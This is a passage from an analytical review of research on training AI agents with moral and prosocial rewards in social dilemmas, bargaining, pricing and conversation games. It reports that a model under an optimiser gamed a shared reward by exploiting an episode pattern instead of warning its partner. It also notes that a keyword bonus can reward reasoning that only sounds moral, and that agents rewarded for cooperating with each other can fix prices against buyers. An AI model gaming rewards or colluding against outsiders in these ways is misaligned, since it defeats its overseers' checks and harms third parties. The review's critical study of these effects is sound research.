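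In Cleanup, the formula's term for dislike of being ahead, which Hughes and colleagues liken to guilt, led two of the five agents to clean the river steadily. In Harvest, the term for dislike of being behind, or envy, worked better. A single envious agent could protect the orchard by fining those who overharvested, though each fine took 50 points from its target and the group lost many points this way. Guilty agents, which Hughes and colleagues call "quite exploitable", could protect the orchard only if nearly all the others were guilty too.

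The benefits of self-restraint arrive late, and learners struggle to connect them with what they did earlier. The extra reward that represents guilt and envy arrives immediately, but when Hughes and colleagues delayed it in their experiments, its benefit disappeared.

Later, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combined altruism and fairness in the reward $(a x^{\rho} + (1-a) y^{\rho})^{1/\rho}$, where $a$ is the weight on the agent's own payoff $x$. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smaller of the two payoffs. Agents with this reward collected more in total and shared it more equally than selfish or inequity-averse agents. Altruism led them to clean the river, and fairness made their contributions more mutual.

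Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, drew their rewards from moral philosophy. Besides the utilitarian and deontological rewards, they defined one for kindness, which pays a fixed amount for cooperating with anybody, and one for equality:

$$1 - \frac{|x - y|}{x + y}.$$

Equality alone is a poor guide because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both score 1. Two players with 1 point each are as equal as two players with 3 points each. The same researchers later applied the utilitarian and deontological rewards to a language model with 2 billion parameters, and most of the training experiments below build on that work.

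Researchers still choose the size of the weight by trial and error. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure it in people. Forty participants had chosen between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner as well. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered participants' happiness when the participants had made the choice themselves, and got a weight of 1.118. They then trained small networks on a similar task, with a penalty of 1.118 times the amount by which a risky choice left the partner below the lottery's average. These agents chose the safe option 46 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people and 10 per cent for agents without the penalty.

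The match is less impressive than it looks because the estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so a zero or negative weight fits the data about as well. Each setting also had only one training run, and a weight of 1 already gave 40 per cent. The agents without guilt had the highest total return, though that figure may count the penalty as a loss. Matching human choices is also a different aim from making the group better off, and a designer has to choose which aim the weight should serve.

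### What the reward has to observe

To include the other player's payoff in a reward, the trainer must know that payoff. In a training game this is easy, because the program that runs the game assigns the payoffs. A company that trains a purchasing agent on real deals does not know what each deal was worth to the supplier. It could ask, but a supplier who knew that the answer would affect the agent's generosity would have a reason to exaggerate.

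Rewards for conduct need less information. The deontological reward depends on the other player's last move and the model's current one, and the kindness reward depends only on the model's move. But outside a matrix game, actions aren't already labelled, so someone has to decide which ones count as cooperating.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested a prosocial reward that doesn't require access to others' payoffs. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then applied that predictor to what it saw happen to the others, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. Small networks trained this way cooperated in all three games tested. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents using these estimates produced more than those that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In a harvesting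 game, agents that saw the true rewards achieved the higher total.

All agents in the main experiments valued the same things, and the method depends on that. In the bargaining game Trust-and-Split, each of ten coins is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other. An agent that judges its partner's coins by its own values will calculate the same total however the players divide them, 100 points if it values each coin at 10 and 10 points if it values each at 1. It will therefore see no collective benefit in giving the coins to the player who values them more, although that is the purpose of cooperating in this game.

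### Free riding when agents share a reward

Rewarding every agent with the group's total can discourage free riding if each agent can detect how its own actions change that total. When the total includes everyone's costs and benefits, an agent that skips its turn at the river lowers its own reward along with everyone else's.

Suppose the payoffs of 100 agents vary independently and by similar amounts. The standard deviation of the total is then ten times that of one agent's payoff, while the effect of one agent's action stays the same size. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the advantage of a helpful action shrinks about tenfold, and the agent mostly receives credit and blame for what others did. Hughes and colleagues mention a known consequence, the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent collects the reward for its teammates' work and never learns to do any itself.

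Another kind of free riding arises when agents share the benefit but each bears the burden of its own effort. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this in 1982 as moral hazard in teams. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned it into a game for language models. An agent could answer an easy question for 0.35 points, or give up those points and spend more to discover a danger that threatened only its partner. A warning led to team success, worth 1 point in total, and Malenfant varied the agent's share of that point. When discovering the danger took 0.10 points, an agent that warned its partner gave up 0.45 points in all. The warning therefore always benefited the team, but it benefited the agent only if its share exceeded 45 per cent.

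GPT-5.6 Sol followed this arithmetic almost exactly. It always paid for the check when its share was just large enough to make checking worthwhile, and never did when its share was just too small. Claude Opus 4.8 switched near the same point but still checked in 46 per cent of the cases where checking lost it points. Claude Fable 5 checked in 98 per cent of those cases, and the models' explanations sometimes mentioned keeping the partner safe. These figures come from games with scripted partners. When both players were live models, Fable checked only 6 per cent of the time at a fee of 0.15.

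A shared reward can also produce success without cooperation. Malenfant let an automatic optimiser rewrite the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the overall score. Team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while checking fell from 51 per cent to almost zero. In the training episodes, the dangerous option always had the highest visible value, so the model could avoid it without a warning. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed that pattern, and to zero when he reversed it.

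### People outside the game

So far "everyone" has meant the players. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, and each charges either 3 or 1. Two of the four buyers would pay up to 4, and the other two up to 2. Buyers all go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

If both sellers charge 3, two buyers purchase and each seller earns 3. If only one seller charges 1, that seller gets all four buyers and earns 4, while the other earns nothing. If both charge 1, each earns 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers, in which cooperating means keeping the price high.

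| Prices | Sellers' total | Buyers' total gain | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| One or both charge 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Cooperation gains the sellers 2 points and loses the buyers 6, yet nearly all the prosocial rewards above support it. When a rival charges 3, the sellers' payoffs sum to 6 if the other seller keeps its price high and 4 if it undercuts. An altruistic weight above 1/3, or a weight above 1/4 on the dislike of being ahead, also favors keeping the price high. The deontological penalty is worse still, because price-fixing cartels use the same rule to enforce their prices: do not undercut a seller who has just kept the price up, and retaliate against one who has not.

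Counting the buyers can reverse the result. If the reward gives both sellers full weight and the buyers a weight of $v$, keeping the price high is worth $6 + 2v$ and undercutting is worth $4 + 8v$. Undercutting is worth more once $v$ exceeds 1/3.

The usual training games have no buyers or other outsiders. In the games that Tennant and colleagues and Piche and colleagues used, only the two players have anything at stake. A model that learned to care about everyone affected would therefore behave identically throughout training to one that learned to side with the other player. Telling them apart would require games that affect outsiders, in which the right move is sometimes to defect against the other player.

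### Acting for somebody else

When an agent negotiates for a customer, the customer is its principal, the person whose interests it is supposed to serve. Suppose the customer would pay up to 100 for something and the seller would accept 60. A sale at any price in between creates a total gain of 40. A price of 99 gives the customer 1 and the seller 39, and a price of 61 reverses the split. An agent rewarded only for the total gain has no reason to bargain over the price, or to resist a fraud that only moves money from the customer to the fraudster.

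Giving the other side's payoff a weight $w$ below 1 fixes this. At a price of $P$ the reward is (100 − P) + w(P − 60), which rises as the price falls whenever $w$ is less than 1. Under the standard payoffs, an agent with $w$ between 1/3 and 1 will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and still bargain for its customer. Similarly, an inequity-averse agent with β between 1/4 and 1/2 cooperates with cooperators and bargains for the lowest price, but above 1/2 it would rather pay 80 and split the gain equally. The customer may be happy with that, but should know about it in advance. Protecting a principal also takes more than loyal negotiation, since the other side may lie or make threats.

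### Whether to count everyone

The best argument for counting everyone is that leaving anyone out gives the agent a reason to harm them when doing so benefits the people it counts. The sellers' agents in the example harm buyers without malice, because the total they maximise leaves buyers out. Someone who uses one agent will meet thousands that work for other people, so most of us stand to lose more from other people's narrow agents than we gain from our own.

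Leaving the choice to each user does not solve this. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, set aside the question of who should decide on an agent's values and treat those values as interchangeable inputs that a user can supply. Two sellers free to choose would have good reason to pick a reward that counts sellers' welfare.

The first objection to counting everyone's welfare is that nobody can measure how much an action is worth to everyone it affects, and a reward built on guesses will teach the model to satisfy the guesses. Including more people also adds noise that hides the effect of the agent's own action. Tennant and colleagues, in their work on small learners, raise the moral objection that maximizing a sum of welfare can justify sacrificing a few people to benefit the rest. Mohamed and colleagues saw a mild version of this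 in their most productive groups, which often left one agent with almost nothing.

A principal can also object that an agent that weighs a stranger's interests equally with its employer's is not really working for the employer. This is a good argument against equal weights, but a weak one for ignoring outsiders. We expect a human agent to drive a hard bargain for a client and also to refuse to fix prices. A reward can reflect both expectations by giving the principal the most weight, the other party less, and outsiders enough that harming them doesn't raise the agent's reward. The weight needed depends on the payoffs. A weight of 1/2 on the other player was more than enough in the first game above, but when one payoff changed by one point, the same weight rewarded the model for betraying cooperators.

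## Training with utilitarian and deontological rewards

Tennant and colleagues applied two of these rewards, previously used with small networks, to a language model. They chose Gemma2-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, because many agents will probably run on models small enough for a personal device. It is far smaller than the frontier models of late 2026, and a larger model might have behaved differently in several of the tests below.

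### The training runs

Training lasted 1,000 episodes. At the start of each one, the program put a randomly generated previous round in the prompt. The model then played five rounds against tit-for-tat, or three against a second model that was also learning, and PPO updated the weights. A full run contained about 5,000 moves against tit-for-tat or 3,000 against the other learner. The prompt always showed the same payoff table and only one earlier round, so only four different histories appeared during training.

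Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards: the model's own payoff, the deontological penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, the sum of both players' payoffs, and the model's own payoff combined with the deontological penalty. All four kept the 6-point penalty for illegal answers. They trained five models on each reward, with different random seeds. They tried other labels for the moves, including A and B, 0 and 1, and random strings, but kept action1 and action2 because those gave the most stable training and the most consistent behaviour. Because they chose the labels this way and left out the runs that failed, the results reflect a favourable set-up more than a typical one.

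The middle columns of this table show how much more reward the model gets in a single round by cooperating than by defecting.

| Reward | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | What the model learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 | −1 | Defects nearly always |
| Deontological penalty | +3 | 0 | Almost never defects against a cooperator, and mostly cooperates |
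| Sum of payoffs | +2 | +2 | Cooperates whatever the other player did |
| Own payoff with penalty | +2 | −1 | Cooperates about half the time, and avoids defecting against a cooperator |

The deontological agents became more cooperative even after a defection, when both moves earned them zero. This is probably because the prompts following cooperation and defection differ by only a few words. An update that makes action1 more probable after cooperation will also make it somewhat more probable after a defection.

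The utilitarian agents learned more slowly, and they defected slightly more when they trained against another learner. Against tit-for-tat, the model can predict the opponent's next move from its own last move. It cannot predict a learner's move this way, and that move changes the joint payoff by 2 points, as much as the model's own move does. This makes the effect of the model's own move harder to identify. But the runs against a learner also had 40 per cent fewer moves, so the model may simply have needed more practice.

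Tennant and colleagues also trained models against opponents that moved at random, always cooperated or always defected. The last two are poorly suited to training a model to follow a conditional rule. If the opponent always defects, the model can receive the deontological penalty only in the first round of an episode, and after that it gets zero reward for either move. A model whose opponent always cooperates gets almost no practice in responding to defection.

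### Credit for one round at a time

The selfish agents' defection against tit-for-tat is not a Nash equilibrium, although Tennant and colleagues describe it as one. Over ten rounds, always defecting earns 13 points and always cooperating earns 30. A player who knows which round is the last can earn 31 by cooperating nine times and then defecting. A player who always defects could therefore more than double its score by switching strategy, whereas in an equilibrium no player can gain by switching alone.

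The selfish agents probably settled on defection because the algorithm treated every round as a separate task. The reward definitions give one number per round and include no sum over later rounds. The experiments used a public software library whose documentation, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, describes an update that takes a list of prompts, a list of answers and one score for each answer. The library's discount factor applies only across the tokens (word pieces) within an answer, and these answers were two tokens long.

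The documentation covers a slightly later version than the one Tennant and colleagues used, and they could have added up the later payoffs themselves before passing in the scores, but nothing in their description suggests that they did. Tit-for-tat's retaliation therefore never counted against the defection that provoked it. It only changed the history in the next prompt, where defecting still earned 1 point more than cooperating.

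The results for the combined reward offer a way to check this. An agent that considers only one round at a time should copy the other player's last move, as the table shows. If it always does so, its behaviour against tit-for-tat depends on which of the four possible histories starts the episode. It cooperates in all five rounds if both players have just cooperated, and in none if both have just defected. If only one has just defected, the players take turns defecting, and the agent cooperates in two or three rounds, depending on who defected. If the four histories are equally likely, the agent cooperates in 10 rounds out of 20 on average, which matches the 50 per cent that Tennant and colleagues report. An agent that valued later rounds at more than a third of the present one would cooperate even after an opening defection, and so would cooperate almost every time. Other mixtures of behaviour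 could also average 50 per cent, so the match doesn't prove that the agents considered only one round at a time, but it is hard to explain if they had been learning to look ahead.

The selfish runs are therefore weak evidence about repeated games. They confirm what the payoffs of a single round predict, and using tit-for-tat as the opponent made little difference to what the model could learn. When Piche and colleagues gave a selfish learner credit for later rounds and paired it with a frozen partner that reciprocated, the learner came to cooperate.

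Training on single rounds also limits what an agent can learn from the utilitarian reward. In slides for their conference talk, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) contrast the deontological agent, which follows a norm "here & now", with consequentialist agents, which maximise a long-term outcome for society. In these experiments, however, both agents learned only from the current round.

An agent that maximised the two players' long-run total would sometimes retaliate. Suppose a partner defects until the agent retaliates, and cooperates from then on. If the agent keeps cooperating, the two players earn a total of 4 points a round. If it retaliates once, they earn only 2 in that round, but 6 in each later round of mutual cooperation. Retaliating therefore loses 2 points once and gains 2 in every later round, which is worthwhile when the discount factor exceeds 1/2. A learner that gets credit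 for one round at a time cannot learn this, so the utilitarian reward taught it to cooperate unconditionally.

### Switching the reward halfway

In another set of runs, Tennant and colleagues rewarded the model with its own payoff for 500 episodes and then with one of the two moral rewards for another 500. They call this "unlearning", meaning that the model changes its priorities, not that it forgets how to play selfishly.

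Selfish play declined against both tit-for-tat and a second learner, but the agents did not become as cooperative as those trained on a moral reward from the start. They had only half as many episodes to learn the moral reward, and they started with a tendency to defect, which made cooperation harder to learn. A model that defects 99 per cent of the time tries cooperating about once in 100 moves, or once in 20 updates. Until it does, the algorithm has no cooperative move to reinforce. These agents did have the advantage of having already learned to give legal answers. Agents trained on a moral reward from the start had to spend part of their training on this, because the untrained model could not do it with the game prompt.

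Tennant and colleagues write that in later tests these agents played much like agents trained only on moral rewards. This doesn't quite fit their other finding, that every agent whose training included the selfish reward did worse on the moral measures than the purely deontological and utilitarian ones. The agents that switched to the utilitarian reward were also unstable, with rewards that varied widely between runs. These results suggest that 500 episodes can reverse much of the selfish behaviour but do not reliably produce the same agent.

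### Moral regret in four other games

To find out whether the agents had learned a principle or only an answer, Tennant and colleagues tested them on games they had not seen. They scored them by *moral regret*, the gap between the highest moral reward that was possible in a game and the moral reward that the agent received:

$$\text{regret} = R_{\text{max}} - R_{\text{received}}.$$

If the players' payoffs in a round of the prisoner's dilemma add up to 4, an agent's regret on that sum is 2, because mutual cooperation would have produced 6. Regret can also be calculated for a value on which the agent was not trained.

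Each agent played ten episodes of five rounds against an opponent that moved at random, with new labels, action3 for cooperating and action4 for defecting. The new games were the stag hunt and these three:

- In *chicken*, two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get nothing. A lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1.
- In *Bach or Stravinsky*, the players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. They get 3 and 2 if both cooperate, 2 and 3 if both defect, and nothing if they differ.
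- In *defective coordination*, two players who cooperate get 1 each, two who defect get 4 each, and players who differ get nothing.

The names of the moves are misleading in the last game, since "defecting" there is the choice that serves both players.

The utilitarian agents had less regret in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, more in the other three games, and by far the most in defective coordination. They cooperated essentially every time, regardless of the payoffs or the opponent's previous move. The regret of an agent that always cooperates is easy to calculate if the opponent picks each move half the time.

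| Game | Highest joint payoff | Average if the agent always cooperates | Average if it always defects | Regret from always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 5 | 3 | 17% |
| Chicken | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 10% |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 31% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Defective coordination | 8 | 1 | 4 | 88% |

This reproduces the order that Tennant and colleagues found, without assuming that the agent cares about joint welfare. Much of the regret is unavoidable. In the stag hunt, no agent can do better than 5.5 on average against a partner who chooses at random. Always cooperating is the best policy for joint welfare in three of the five games and ties for best in Bach or Stravinsky. Defective coordination is the only game that can distinguish an agent that maximises joint welfare from one that always cooperates, and the utilitarian agents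 chose the wrong move in it.

Tennant and colleagues suggest two explanations for this failure. Training on a game where mutual cooperation is best may have biased the agent towards cooperating, or the agent may be unable to take the opponent's previous move into account. The bias is the better explanation. A random opponent's last move doesn't predict its next one, so an agent that ignored it would do no worse. The agent did need to read the payoffs, but in training it saw the same payoffs 5,000 times and could earn the highest reward without using them.

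The deontological agents had very little regret by their own standard in all the games. From this, Tennant and colleagues conclude in their slides that norm-based policies generalise better than consequentialist ones. But the deontological standard is easier to meet. An agent can satisfy it in every game by always cooperating, whereas avoiding utilitarian regret requires understanding each new payoff table. The utilitarian agents did as well by the deontological standard as the deontological agents did.

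The norm can even be harmful outside the prisoner's dilemma. In defective coordination, two players who have just cooperated and both obey the norm will keep cooperating. They will have zero deontological regret but earn only 1 point each, when they could earn 4 each by both switching to defection.

The deontological agents transferred more than a fixed answer to the new games. Tennant and colleagues report that these agents mostly defected after a defection and almost never after cooperation, so they were responding to the opponent's move under labels they had not seen in training. This fits poorly with the general preference for cooperation they showed in training. In a separate test without payoffs, they returned cooperation more often than chance, but Tennant and colleagues do not list them among the agents that returned defection more often than chance. Whether they retaliate matters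 because an agent that does is much harder to exploit.

### Swapped labels and missing payoffs

Tennant and colleagues also reused the original labels but swapped their meanings, so that action2 now meant cooperating. The selfish agents then appeared very moral, and the morally trained agents appeared less moral. Both kept choosing the label that had earned them rewards in training, even though the payoff table they were given showed that it now meant the opposite.

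The order of the table's rows and columns also affected the agents' choices. When Tennant and colleagues reversed both, the selfish agents cooperated more than the deontological and utilitarian ones. Reversing only one made little difference, so no single position in the table explains the choices. The agents may have relied on several cues about which label comes first, and changed their answer only when enough of those cues were reversed.

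This weakens the evidence from the new games. In those games, action3 meant cooperating and action4 meant defecting, so the lower-numbered label still came first in the table and still meant cooperation. An agent that had learned to choose the first label would have looked like one that had learned to cooperate. This could explain the utilitarian agents' behaviour, but the deontological agents' response to the opponent's last move is harder to explain this way.

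Further tests changed the wording of the dilemma:

- A version that described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table produced almost the same choices as the original.
- A version without numbers was about two flatmates, each of whom could clean the flat or wait for the other to do it. Choices were closer to random, though the morally trained agents still leaned towards cleaning and the selfish ones towards waiting.
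- A version that named the prisoner's dilemma and told the model to assume the usual payoffs gave similar results to the one about flatmates.

The success with sentences is evidence that the behaviour does not depend on the exact format. The result for the named game does not add to this evidence, because that prompt does not specify which label means cooperating. An agent that favours action3 there can only be following a habit tied to the labels.

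The same problem affects three prompts that contained no dilemma. The first asked the model to choose action3 or action4, the second added that it was playing a game, and the third also gave the other player's previous move. Once the prompt mentioned a game, most of the trained models answered with one of the two labels more than 80 per cent of the time, and the deontological agents strongly favoured the label they had learned to associate with cooperating. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the moral values might have carried over to games in general, but acknowledge that the model may just have learned to pick the first label. The second explanation is more convincing, because a choice between two meaningless labels cannot be cooperative or selfish.

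### Asking for points and rewarding something else

Training a model on moral rewards while its prompt still asks for the highest possible score has some merit, because any cooperation then comes from the training and not from the prompt. A user who wanted a cooperative agent would also want it to resist a casual request for more points. But the training never varied the request, so the model had no way to learn when to follow it. It may have learned to put a moral rule above the instruction, to ignore the last line of the prompt, or to interpret "highest score" as the joint score. An experimenter could tell these apart by asking the trained model which move would earn it the most points, without asking it to play.

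The experiments also do not show whether training was necessary. Tennant and colleagues tried adding a moral character to the untrained model's prompt, for example a utilitarian who maximises the sum of all players' payoffs. The model still could not produce legal answers, so they could not compare prompting with training. A larger model can answer in the right format and often responds strongly to moral framing, as the MoralSim experiments showed. With such a model, a sentence in the prompt might achieve some of what the training did here.

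Answers were limited to two tokens, so the agents' reasons are unknown. An agent that added up the payoffs and one that always chose the first label would both print "action1". The limit also kept the model from working through a new payoff table in writing, which may have made the failure in defective coordination more likely.

The prompt includes only one past round, which limits what even a well-trained agent could do. A partner who defected once by mistake looks exactly like one who has defected 50 times, so the agent can copy the last move but cannot forgive a first offence and punish a third. Training also did not teach it how to treat a partner it has not played before, because every training prompt included a previous round.

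### What the two names describe

The words "utilitarian" and "deontological" describe the rewards accurately enough, but they describe the agents poorly. A utilitarian maximizes total welfare and would therefore defect in the defective coordination game, but the agents trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated. In tests where the action labels kept their original meaning, everything these agents did was consistent with unconditional cooperation. Some of the other results fit better with agents simply picking the first label.

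The term "deontological" is also too strong. Deontological ethics, which Tennant and colleagues trace to Kant, judges actions by whether they conform to moral norms. The training used a single norm, which a selfish player with enough foresight would also obey against tit-for-tat. The agents behaved like reciprocal cooperators in some tests and unconditional cooperators in others, and neither behaviour requires a commitment to duty.

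The gap between matching a moral answer and reasoning morally extends beyond this study. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and warn that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments and may not adequately assess moral reasoning.

A different training set could make the names more accurate. If the best joint outcome sometimes required cooperating and sometimes defecting, and the action labels changed meaning from game to game, the model could earn the full utilitarian reward only by comparing the payoffs. Tennant and colleagues recommend a more diverse set of prompts and games. A later study, *Pedagogical Games*, found that moral training carried over to unrelated text environments from repeated public goods games, but not from two-player games of reciprocity like this one.

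## Training by example, by judged reasoning and in social conversation

Training a model to answer one payoff table thousands of times with a single label does little to teach it what the numbers mean. Researchers have tried to give models more to learn from by training them on worked solutions to a game, rewarding their written reasoning about moral dilemmas, and rewarding what they say in open conversation.

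### Worked solutions to a sequential dilemma

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on solved examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. This kind of supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce each word of the given answer, and doesn't need a reward or an opponent.

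They trained two agents. *Homo economicus* maximises its own expected payoff. *Homo moralis* gives equal weight to its expected payoff and to what it would get if the other player used the same strategy. They trained each agent on 400 examples, each with different payoffs. A program calculated the best strategy on the assumption that other players behave like the people in an earlier laboratory experiment. In that experiment, 33 per cent cooperated when moving first, 28 per cent returned cooperation and 11 per cent cooperated after a defection.

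The training examples included the payoff calculation. In one, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. The second mover cooperates with probability 0.28 if the first mover cooperates and 0.11 if the first mover defects. A first mover therefore expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting. Given these payoffs, *Homo economicus* should cooperate when moving first and always defect when moving second. The payoffs vary, so the model has to use them to choose its move.

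Lu and colleagues then tested the agents 50 times on each of six sets of payoffs.

| How often the player cooperates | People | GPT-4o before training | *Homo economicus* | *Homo moralis* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| After the other cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| After the other defected | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |

The moral agent looks much like the original GPT-4o, but it responded to the payoffs. It always returned cooperation in five of the six sets of payoffs but did so only 32 per cent of the time in the other, whereas a model that had simply learned to cooperate would not have changed its play. In that set, mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points, while a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator 10. If the second mover always defected after the first cooperated, players who were equally likely to move first or second would average 50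 points, more than the 45 they would get by both cooperating.

However, the change came at the wrong point. When mutual cooperation was worth 55 instead of 45 and mutual defection 20 instead of 15, the agent always cooperated, even though the formula still favoured defecting after the other player cooperated.

### Did the agents learn the preference or only the answers?

Lu and colleagues compare their method to imitation learning, which raises the concern that the model copies a pattern of answers without acquiring the preference behind them. The behavior of the *Homo economicus* agent supports this concern. It cooperated every time it moved first, although this was the better move in only one of the six payoff sets under the assumptions in its training examples, and in none under its own stated forecasts. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data caused this. To distinguish self-interest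 from other motives, they had selected many examples in which cooperating first was the best move.

The agent's play in other games is harder to reconcile with self-interest. A self-interested receiver in a trust game would keep everything, but the agent returned money 55 per cent of the time. It did so more often when keeping everything was worth 90 points (77 per cent) than when it was worth 80 (33 per cent). In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. *Homo economicus* always rejected an offer of 15 points, even though rejecting it left the agent with only 10. The original GPT-4o had accepted the same offer 54 per cent of the time, so training on self-interested examples made the model less self-interested here.

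Lu and colleagues also estimated which preferences best explained each agent's choices. The weight κ on the moral part of the formula rose from 0.05 in GPT-4o to 0.41 in the moral agent, close to the intended 0.5. But it also rose to 0.17 in *homo economicus*, where it should have been zero. The moral agent kept a strong dislike of being ahead, which was not in its training formula.

Fine-tuning had an effect that a short prompt did not. When Lu and colleagues only told GPT-4o to be self-interested or to follow Kantian morality, it cooperated at high rates in both cases. A prompt that set out the calculation might have worked better.

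### Driverless cars and prices

Lu and colleagues next asked the agents about a driverless car that must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians. GPT-4o and both trained agents always answered that sacrificing the passenger was the moral choice.

A second study asked the agents to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy a car that saves the most lives if they would be in it with a companion. *Homo economicus* averaged 20 when the companion was a family member and 87.5 when it was a coworker, while the moral agent averaged about 66 and 67. Lu and colleagues interpret this as *Homo economicus* acting on self-interest, which responds to personal stakes, and the moral agent following an impartial rule.

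The rest of the data does not support this well. A self-interested passenger would want a car that protects its passengers whoever the companion is, but *homo economicus* rated its interest in such a car at 0 with family and about 1 with a coworker. The moral agent's answers were close to those of the original GPT-4o, which averaged 66 and 71. The answers that averaged 20 also have exactly the spread they would have if one in five was 100 and the rest were 0, so the agent may have been answering a question about degree in the yes-or-no format of its training.

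In the pricing test, two copies of an agent set prices for 300 rounds, and Lu and colleagues repeated this three times. Sellers who each maximise profit in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales.

| Average price in the last 20 rounds | GPT-4o | *Homo economicus* | *Homo moralis* |
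|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt about long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Prompt about undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

Buyers did best with the moral agents, but the agents' supposed preference does not explain this. A seller who asks what would happen if its rival charged the same price should move towards the monopoly price, which would leave buyers worse off.

### Rewarding moral reasoning

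*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) used reinforcement learning on dilemmas written in prose, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. For each of 680 dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 chose between two actions by reasoning from each of three moral frameworks: utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Its choices differed between frameworks on 171 dilemmas. An and Du used 119 of these for training and 50 others for testing.

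They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, once for each framework. The model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. It received 3 points for the action that Claude had chosen under that framework, −1 for the other action and −3 for an unclear answer. It also received 0.3 points for each word it used from a list of terms typical of the framework, up to 2 points.

This bonus can teach the model to sound more utilitarian whichever action it chooses. An and Du argue that it cannot produce answers that only sound right, because a wrong choice with every keyword earns 1 point and a right choice with none earns 3. That is true of a single answer, but GRPO compares four answers to the same dilemma. If all four choose the same action, their rewards differ only because of the keywords. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so even a small difference in vocabulary produces a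 full-sized advantage.

The *alignment score* in the results also needs some care. For each framework $f$, a raw score $s_f$ gives the share of that framework's preferred actions that the model chooses. The alignment score is then

$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_g e^{s_g/\tau}},$$

where the sum covers all three frameworks, so the three scores add up to 1. A small τ turns a modest lead into a large one. With τ = 0.1, raw scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. This is almost what the model scored before GRPO, with 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 for each of the others.

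After training, the utilitarian score on the test dilemmas was 0.964, a gain of 0.757, though this does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice in 96 per cent of cases. The deontological score rose by 0.450 to 0.657 halfway through training and then declined, which An and Du say may be due to overfitting or instability. They report the highest score reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training. This makes little difference to the utilitarian result, which peaked at the last step, but it inflates the deontological one.

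Training on virtue ethics lowered the score. An and Du think the model already favoured virtue ethics too strongly for training to add much. That would weaken the learning signal, because four answers that all choose the virtuous action differ only in their keywords. But a weaker signal doesn't explain why the score fell, and a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

The model had not seen the test dilemmas, and the test prompt mentioned no moral framework, so it was not just recalling answers or following a cue. But it could have learned to favour the second option or to break rules, and either shortcut would make it look more utilitarian even if it weighed no outcomes. In the evaluation data, the second of the two actions was the utilitarian choice 41 per cent of the time and the deontological choice only 25 per cent. Swapping the order of the options would test for the first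 shortcut, and dilemmas in which breaking the rule does more harm than good would test for the second. The model's written reasoning cannot show whether it weighed outcomes, because the training rewarded utilitarian vocabulary.

### Conversations with private goals

The dilemmas in *MoralReason* have no other player who reacts, so a model cannot learn from them when to insist, give way or make an offer. SOTOPIA, a role-playing environment from 2023, provides this practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as combining 90 social scenarios with 40 characters with their own personalities, occupations, secrets and relationships. Two models play characters with private goals. In one scenario of this type, Ethan wants Benjamin to take his turns in a board game faster, without offending him.

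Another language model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it on seven points, including how far the character achieved its goal, what happened to the relationship, and whether the character kept its secrets. These scores are difficult to train on because each covers the whole conversation, so it is hard to tell which remarks helped.

In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) solved this by rating each remark after the conversation ended. GPT-4o played both characters, then reread each conversation and rated every remark's contribution to the outcome from 0 to 1. The remark's reward was this rating times the conversation's score, so a remark rated 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 got 4. The team calculated this separately for the goal, the relationship and the knowledge gained, put the three on a common scale and averaged them. They then trained a second model to predict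 this average from the conversation up to that point, and used its predictions as the reward when training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO.

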